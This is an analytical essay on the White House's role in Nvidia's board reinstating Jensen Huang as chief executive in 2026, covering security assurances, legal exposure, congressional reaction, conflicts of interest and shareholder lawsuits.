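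Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, and longer for some crimes. Huang testified that the affair began in 2024 and lasted until early 2026, according to ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 12-6-26* (2026). If he committed a crime in its first year, prosecutors could charge him as late as 2029, after Trump leaves office. Blanche's word would not bind the next attorney general. Huang would need something like a written agreement with prosecutors to protect himself, and no one has reported that he has one.

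At the November press conference, a reporter asked Blanche whether he had assured Trump that Huang would not be indicted. Blanche nodded but did not elaborate. If the nod meant yes, he had gone well beyond describing the evidence to predict, or even promise, the outcome of investigations that were still running.

By 6 December he was more careful. He said that the Justice Department had no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia, but that it would charge anyone at the company, including its chief executive, if it found one. He called Nvidia a good corporate citizen "as of today". According to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026), he said Trump had answered the question of whether the department had evidence of a crime. That question is much easier to answer than whether Huang had been exonerated.

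### Why a target of spies need not be disloyal

No one has published evidence that Huang betrayed the United States, though some of his critics have accused him of it. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told him at the Senate hearing, "I think you sold out your country." Intelligence services target people for what they know or whom they can influence, and the targets may not know it. Almost any foreign service would want a source close to the head of Nvidia.

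The FBI usually helps such people through a "defensive briefing", which warns them how foreign spies operate. Reuters reports that the bureau gave Nvidia's leaders at least two. It is unclear whether these were routine or concerned Alice Huang, and whether Jensen Huang attended. He would have shown much worse judgement if he had ignored a specific warning about her than if he had never received one.

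But loyalty doesn't settle the board's question either. A loyal executive can reveal secrets to someone he trusts, or slowly adopt her view of what Nvidia should sell to China. For this reason, American rules say officials may refuse a security clearance over foreign ties or hidden conduct without finding the person disloyal. Huang doesn't need a clearance to be chief executive, but the same reasoning applies to him.

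By his own testimony, he continued the affair after Megaspeed came under federal investigation and Nvidia stopped selling to it. This raises doubts about his judgement, whatever his loyalties. The publicity reduced the risk of blackmail because the affair was no longer secret, but it could not undo anything he had already told her.

Margaret Brennan, the host of *Face the Nation*, asked Blanche whether Huang had been the victim of a Chinese intelligence operation and whether FBI counterintelligence had debriefed him. Blanche said he could not say whether Huang was a victim, and he did not answer the question about a debriefing. If agents had not taken the obvious first step of interviewing Huang by 22 November, the assurance rested on a review that left out the person who knew most about the relationship.

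### Trump's remark about a pardon

Trump also said a pardon for Huang was an option. Vance said on 25 November that he had seen no evidence of criminal conduct, so Huang didn't need a pardon.

A president can pardon someone for federal crimes before prosecutors bring charges, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon. The remark therefore does not necessarily imply that Trump thought Huang was guilty, since an innocent man might want a pardon as protection from a hostile future administration.

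The possibility of a pardon does, however, change what the second half of the assurance was worth. A director who believed Trump would pardon Huang had less reason to fear an indictment, whatever investigators later found. Huang's safety from prosecution would then depend on the president's favour as well as the evidence. There is no public sign that anyone mentioned a pardon to the directors before they voted. If someone did, the directors were weighing an offer of protection along with the government's information.

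A pardon would also leave most of Nvidia's problems in place. It would not protect the company from prosecution or Huang from a civil case by the SEC, and it would not show that he could be trusted with the company's secrets.

### The administration's best reply

The administration's best defence is that US agencies had Alice Huang under surveillance by the spring and prosecutors were examining her former company's dealings. If Jensen Huang had been passing her secrets, one of those efforts would probably have found some sign of it. Officials who found none had no proper basis for investigating him, and treating him as a suspect because he had slept with her would have been unfair. When the directors asked directly, the government told them what it knew.

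This is a persuasive answer to the charge that Huang was a Chinese agent, but less persuasive on whether he was a security risk, because surveillance can miss private conversations and Blanche still could not say two weeks later whether Chinese intelligence had targeted him. An accurate assurance would have been that the government had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang, had not investigated him, and was still investigating the woman and the company at the centre of the affair. The directors may have heard that in private. If so, Nvidia's confident announcement left out the parts investors most needed to know.

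The administration has not published a written assessment that would settle the point. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Trump Gave Nvidia's Board Assurances*, noted on the day of the reinstatement that no filing confirmed the promise Trump described. The closest substitute is Trump's social media post of 26 November. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Trump doubles down on support for Nvidia CEO amid national security concerns*, Trump called Huang "absolutely fine" and said he had "a lot of information" behind that view, but did not disclose the information.

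Officials have good reason to keep surveillance of a suspected spy secret, but they could still publish a short summary naming the agencies that reviewed the question and stating how confident each was. Congress may learn more in a classified session planned for 10 December, which Brennan mentioned in the broadcast transcribed in *Face The Nation 12-06-2026* (Christopher, 2026). Lawmakers could use the session to ask whether Clayton's agencies gave Trump a written judgement before he called the board, and whether any of them dissented.

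## Whether the president should have intervened

Trump told Nvidia's directors that they could safely rehire Huang and that they should. Even a thorough security review would have supported only the first claim. Trump's government licenses the company's exports and is investigating its customers. His defenders think the stakes justified the pressure. His critics include lawmakers from both parties, Trump supporters who wanted a harder line on China, and scholars who study company boards.

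### The case for stepping in

Nvidia is so large that any president would have to care what happens to it. Fried (2026), in *Harvard Law professor*, writes that it is worth more than all the German companies in Frankfurt's broad CDAX index combined. Madhani and Rugaber cite a Columbia economist's projection that companies could invest $10.3 trillion in AI between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of American economic output.

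On 3 December, while Huang was testifying in the Senate, Trump wrote, "I don't want to be presiding over a Financial Collapse," and vowed not to end up like Herbert Hoover, who was president when the Great Depression began. Spiering (2026) writes in *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* that Trump wants credit for preventing another depression with a "personal bailout" that cost taxpayers nothing.

Later share prices weaken this argument. *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reported that Nvidia was trading at around $130 on 7 December, so most of the gain from the reinstatement had gone within two weeks. The shares might have fallen further without Huang, though there is no way to measure this. But AI shares had been falling before he left, so Trump had little reason to think that Huang's return would stop the decline.

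The argument about competition with China depends on whether Huang's work helps the United States. He told senators that selling chips around the world, including weaker ones to China, brings in tax revenue that can pay for the American military. If he is right, losing him hurts the country. But many in Congress believe those exports mainly help China catch up, in which case his skill at selling chips is a reason to replace him.

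Trump's defenders can also point out that the directors asked for the government's view. Fried blames the administration for Huang's fall. He thinks a leak from inside it made the directors fear that keeping Huang would bring legal action against Nvidia, and conceivably against themselves. On this view, Trump repaired damage his own officials had done.

The dates don't fit Fried's theory well. The directors were still backing Huang ten days after the leak became public, and turned on him only after the report of an affair with an employee. Fried's main evidence is that the board took Huang back promptly once Trump had reassured it, which suggests that Huang's conduct mattered less to the directors than Jones had told investors. But if Fried is right, Jones gave shareholders a misleading reason for Huang's departure.

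Much of the business world was pleased, and CBS News reported that prominent technology figures applauded the decision. Kahn (2026), in *Incompetent or pragmatic?*, quotes Jeff Christian, who runs an executive search firm, as saying that Huang's absence had left "a gaping hole in the industry". The applause shows how highly these people valued Huang, though some of them also had money at stake. It is little evidence of whether a president should have brought him back.

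### Objections in Congress

Many Democrats attacked Trump's motives. Chuck Schumer, who leads them in the Senate, accused him of putting his own finances and "the needs of his billionaire buddies" before national security, according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia sparks bipartisan backlash on Capitol Hill* (Kight, Solender and Santaliz, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, who will chair the Senate Banking Committee from January, demanded that the administration disclose what "input" it had given the board and which officials had given it.

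The Republicans who spoke up mostly doubted the security assurance. Senator John Cornyn of Texas asked, "Based on what?" Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota said the risk of a Chinese agent extorting Huang was reason enough not to rehire him. Senator John Curtis of Utah wanted to know who in the government had weighed in and what they had told the board. Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska went furthest, writing that Nvidia should have ignored the administration's "inexplicable desire to save Huang" (Mollman, 2026, *Full List of Republicans Breaking With Trump Over Jensen Huang's Nvidia Return*).

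Several of these Republicans had little left to fear from Trump. Bacon is retiring, and Cornyn lost his seat after Trump endorsed his primary opponent. *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026) reports that senior Republicans stayed mostly quiet. The critics may have been acting on grudges, or other Republicans may have agreed with them and kept silent. The criticism from Curtis and Cramer is slight evidence for the second explanation, since both have years left in their terms.

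Trump has replied to all of them that the government checked and found nothing. This is a fair answer to Bacon, who also wrote that a Chinese spy had "compromised and exploited" Huang, because nobody has published proof of that. But it doesn't answer Curtis's question about who had checked and on what basis, and Attorney General Blanche has since declined to explain how the administration reached its conclusion.

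### Conservatives and the China hawks

A week before the reinstatement, some of Trump's supporters hoped the scandal would end his friendship with the technology industry. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, said it was time to "cut off all the chips" (Curi, 2026, *MAGA figures hope Jensen Huang's spy scandal finally breaks Trump's embrace*). Trump rescued Huang instead, and Scribner (2026), in *MAGA splinters further over Trump's Nvidia shocker*, describes the backlash as the latest public disagreement between Trump and his movement.

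China hawks lost less from Huang's return than they feared. Political Wire's *Trump Delivers Setback to China Hawks* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that his return was a blow to officials who favour a tough line on China, a position Huang once called "unpatriotic". But according to the same report, Trump kept the new, tighter controls on advanced chip exports, although Huang's allies had lobbied against such limits for months. This is good evidence that Trump was not just doing whatever Nvidia wanted. The hawks still worry that Huang can again argue for looser rules to a president who likes him.

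Other critics objected to the intervention itself. *When the President Calls the Board* (Barber, 2026) argues that Trump broke with the principle that most economic decisions belong in private hands, which Ronald Reagan had made central to Republican conservatism. Trump's defenders would presumably answer that Reagan never faced a company this important to both the stock market and the contest with China. That is true, but presidents can usually find a reason to treat a particular company as an exception.

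In *Trump's Bet on Jensen Huang and Nvidia Carries Political Risks*, National Review's executive editor, Wright (2026), warns that Trump has tied himself to Nvidia's performance and to anything investigators later learn about what Huang knew. The first risk was smaller than Wright implies, because Trump had already staked the economy's growth on AI and voters would have blamed him for a crash whoever ran Nvidia. He could have avoided the second by waiting for the investigators to finish.

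### Trump's shares and the ballroom donation

Trump owned Nvidia stock worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, according to the financial disclosure that Madhani and Rugaber cite. A year earlier, his holdings were worth between $615,000 and $1.3 million. The ranges are wide because federal filers report brackets instead of exact values. A holding worth as much as his was at the end of 2025 would have gained about $4 million to $18 million on paper from the 31% rise on the day of the reinstatement.

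Representative Robert Garcia, the California Democrat who will chair the House Oversight Committee, said that no president should take part in board decisions at a company he has invested in. The White House replied that outside institutions manage Trump's money. Its spokesman Davis Ingle said they use computer models to copy well-known stock indexes, and that neither Trump nor his family can influence what the accounts buy or sell.

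Ingle's answer addresses the suspicion that Trump picked Nvidia or timed his trades, but Trump still gains when the shares rise. Unlike the owner of a blind trust, he can know that he holds Nvidia, because his disclosure form lists it. He can also move its share price by giving an interview.

Even so, the shares were probably a minor motive. A few million dollars is not much to a billionaire, and Trump has long treated the stock market as a measure of his success as president. He would have had a strong reason to want Nvidia's share price to rise even if he had owned no shares.

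Federal law would have kept most officials with that much Nvidia stock out of the matter. Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids executive branch employees to take part personally and substantially in a particular government matter that affects their finances. Section 202 exempts the president and the vice president. The usual justification is that nobody else can do the president's job, so requiring him to step aside whenever he had a financial interest could leave important decisions unmade. This makes sense for vetoing a bill or commanding troops, but it is a weaker excuse for lobbying a company's board, which no president has a duty to do.

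The exemption does not cover cabinet secretaries, so a significant personal stake in Nvidia would have been a legal problem for Lutnick or Bessent. Insider trading is illegal even for presidents. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wants Congress to examine "what stock positions took place before the announcement". Few officials knew about the talks, so investigators would have a short list of people to check.

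Gallego also guessed that a donation to Trump's White House ballroom played a part in the rescue. Huang had contributed to the project. Lotz reports that, according to Khanna, Huang told lawmakers on 1 December that "someone from the White House", not Trump, had asked him for the money. Khanna said Huang donated while the administration was reviewing its AI chip export policy, but that Huang denied the two were connected.

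That timing raises more doubts about export policy than about the reinstatement. Huang appears to have given the money before he had any reason to expect he would need help, so he is very unlikely to have been paying for his reinstatement. He may have been buying general goodwill, which is usually legal. To prove bribery, prosecutors would have to show that an official agreed to do something in return.

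The request is troubling even if there was no deal, because a chief executive whose sales depend on government licences can't comfortably refuse when the White House asks for money. If Khanna's account is accurate, the official who asked has at least as much to explain as Huang does.

### What the directors owed shareholders

Governance scholars directed much of their criticism at the board. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang*, quotes Charles Elson, formerly of the University of Delaware, who asked whether anyone could rely on Huang's statements after he hid an affair from the directors. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale said all the directors should resign. In the Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026), Peter Cohan of Babson College said the board should have listened to Trump but kept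 looking for a new chief executive. He said that giving in had taught Huang he could get away with anything.

Fried thinks these critics have forgotten what boards are for. He argues that company policies exist to protect stockholders, so directors shouldn't enforce one at a cost of $1 trillion in market value. He expects the internal investigation to end in a reprimand and a pay cut, which he says would hold Huang accountable without severely harming investors.

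A pay cut would barely affect Huang. His total pay for the 2026 fiscal year was $36 million, according to a shareholder complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Shareholder Sues Jensen Huang and Other Officers and Directors* (2026), and his Nvidia stock is worth more than $100 billion. Dismissal was the one penalty likely to matter to him, and the directors had just withdrawn it. Fried may still be right that keeping Huang out would have cost shareholders more, but he can't also claim that a pay cut would be as effective as dismissal.

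The law is unlikely to settle this dispute. Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware, where a company's affairs "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", as quoted in *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (Kahl, 2026). Trump's wishes therefore did not legally bind the directors. They owed Nvidia a duty of care, which required them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which required them to put the company's interests ahead of their own and Huang's.

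Courts rarely second-guess how directors carry out these duties. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that they were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A decision can be unwise and still survive. A shareholder who wants to overcome the presumption generally has to show one of the following:

- Most of the directors had a personal stake in the decision or were not independent of someone who did.
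- They were grossly negligent in gathering information.
- They acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly harming the company.

Delaware lets companies exempt their directors from damages for gross negligence, and most large companies do. A shareholder seeking damages therefore usually has to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

The directors could have been loyal to shareholders in rehiring Huang, however improper Trump's pressure was, if they thought Nvidia would otherwise lose its export licences. They would face more legal risk if they did it to protect themselves. Ann Lipton, the Colorado law professor, told Rogelberg that they could have been liable for failing in their oversight or going along with securities fraud if they had not pushed Huang out. A shareholder could argue that the assurance appealed to them because it lowered their own risk, but would need evidence that they voted for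 that reason.

#### The lawsuits

One shareholder, Rob Jennis, trustee of the Jennis Trust, sued over the rehiring in Delaware's Court of Chancery on 4 December. According to KFBK News Radio's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Huang's Rehiring* (2026), he says the directors breached their duties by acting before their outside lawyers had finished investigating, and that Trump's endorsement was no substitute for that work. This is his most persuasive point, since the directors had hired those lawyers to answer much the same question.

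Jennis also alleges that at least half of the directors are not independent of Huang. A shareholder who wants to sue on a company's behalf must normally first ask its board to bring the case. Delaware law waives this requirement if at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially, so the allegation may decide whether Jennis's case can proceed.

Jennis's complaint treats each director's vote for Huang as confirmation that "the board acts at his direction". The votes are weak evidence of this, because the board had accepted Huang's resignation, and probably forced it, 11 days earlier. The directors' long friendships and business ties with Huang would help Jennis more. Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School told the Associated Press that directors should serve eight years at most, because they stop being independent after that. This is a view of good practice, whereas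 a judge would look for ties that could have swayed a particular director.

Jennis may also struggle to show that rehiring Huang cost Nvidia anything. The company gained nearly $1 trillion in value on the day of the announcement, which Fried calls the largest one-day dollar gain on record for any company. Jennis suggests in the complaint that damages could include a $290 billion share repurchase plan. The board authorised the plan in 2025, when, Jennis says, Huang's concealment of the affair was inflating the stock. If so, the harm came from the concealment and began long before the directors rehired him.

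Other shareholders had sued before the reinstatement. A proposed class action filed on 9 November accuses Nvidia and Huang of misleading investors about national security concerns and risks to the company's reputation, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Over CEO's Fling With Suspected Spy*. Bot Mutiny describes a complaint filed on 18 November over allegedly false statements connected with Megaspeed. These cases could cost Nvidia money, but they won't decide whether the directors were entitled to listen to Trump.

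### Was it unprecedented?

The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Political Wire, called the White House's lobbying of the board "unprecedented". Presidents have tried to influence who runs a company before, and Trump had done so 15 months earlier.

On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign immediately because of his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump at the White House within days, won him over and kept his job. Later that month the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel in exchange for some $8.9 billion in federal awards it had not yet paid out.

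Trump wanted Tan removed because of his links to China but wanted Huang reinstated despite his. The cases differ, since Tan's ties were investments and Huang's was an affair. But Trump's treatment of the two men is easier to explain by how well he knew them than by any rule about security.

Nvidia had also dealt with Trump in August 2025, when it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from sales of certain older chips to China in return for export licences. Some lawyers questioned the deal because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The company had already learned from the deal that its licences could depend on a bargain with the president, though the deal had nothing to do with who ran Nvidia.

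| Case | What the government wanted | Its main leverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 2009 | Chief executive Rick Wagoner to step aside | Rescue money | Wagoner left |
| Intel, August 2025 | Tan to resign | Federal grants and Trump's public criticism | Tan stayed, and the government took a stake |
| Nvidia, August 2025 | A share of some sales to China | Export licences | Nvidia agreed to pay 15% |
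| Nvidia, November 2026 | Huang's return | The security assurance, with export licences in the background | The board reinstated him |

The General Motors case is the nearest precedent that succeeded. Barack Obama's administration asked Wagoner to resign while offering more public money to keep the company alive. Private lenders often demand new management before they rescue a failing business, so the government was acting much as a bank would. Nvidia was highly profitable and needed no rescue, but it did need permission to export and information that only the government had. Companies can't opt out of export controls or a criminal investigation the way they can turn down a loan.

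The Straits Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026) says Trump went further this time by entering a boardroom decision over who should lead a company. He had also tried to influence who led Intel, but by attacking Tan in public. At Nvidia, he and his officials privately lobbied directors to reinstate Huang after the board had removed him. The government was neither an owner of Nvidia nor a lender to it. Barber finds no clear precedent for that in the modern presidency. The Journal's word is fair if it refers to this combination, though Basu's description of the episode as "among the most extraordinary presidential interventions in corporate history" is safer.

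The administration had also pushed in the opposite direction a week before the vote, when Bessent publicly urged the board to find its next leader outside Nvidia. Anyone who thinks the government should stay out of such choices should object to that too, even if they were glad to see Huang go. Nvidia's directors had to guess which cabinet member spoke for the president, and companies will face the same problem if officials keep taking sides. *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an expert who calls the administration's approach "chaotic state capitalism".

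Trump could have avoided most of these objections by keeping his opinion of Huang to himself and having his officials answer the board's security question in writing, stating the limits of their answer. The directors would have had what they asked for, and shareholders could have been more confident that the board had made its own decision. But the board might then have reached a different decision, which Trump was unwilling to accept.

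### The political cost for Vance

The intervention may hurt Vance more politically than Trump, who cannot run for president again. Vance is widely expected to seek the Republican nomination in 2028, and PBS News' *Trump's intervention on behalf of Jensen Huang* (2026) describes the affair as more campaign fuel for Democrats, many of whom are still looking for a message on AI. Democrats will control Congress from January, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has promised a "wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Khanna's account of a call from Vance to the board gives Democrats a reason to investigate Vance too.

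Marco Rubio, another possible candidate, is in a better position than Vance because he can point to the memo in which he warned about Huang, whereas Vance would have to explain why he helped reinstate Huang. Still, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, named Rubio alongside Trump and Vance when he said that national security was "for sale". Vance can say that he helped save an important company from a panic if the investigations clear Huang and Nvidia recovers. If they find that secrets reached China, a Republican rival could use the call against Vance before any Democrat could.
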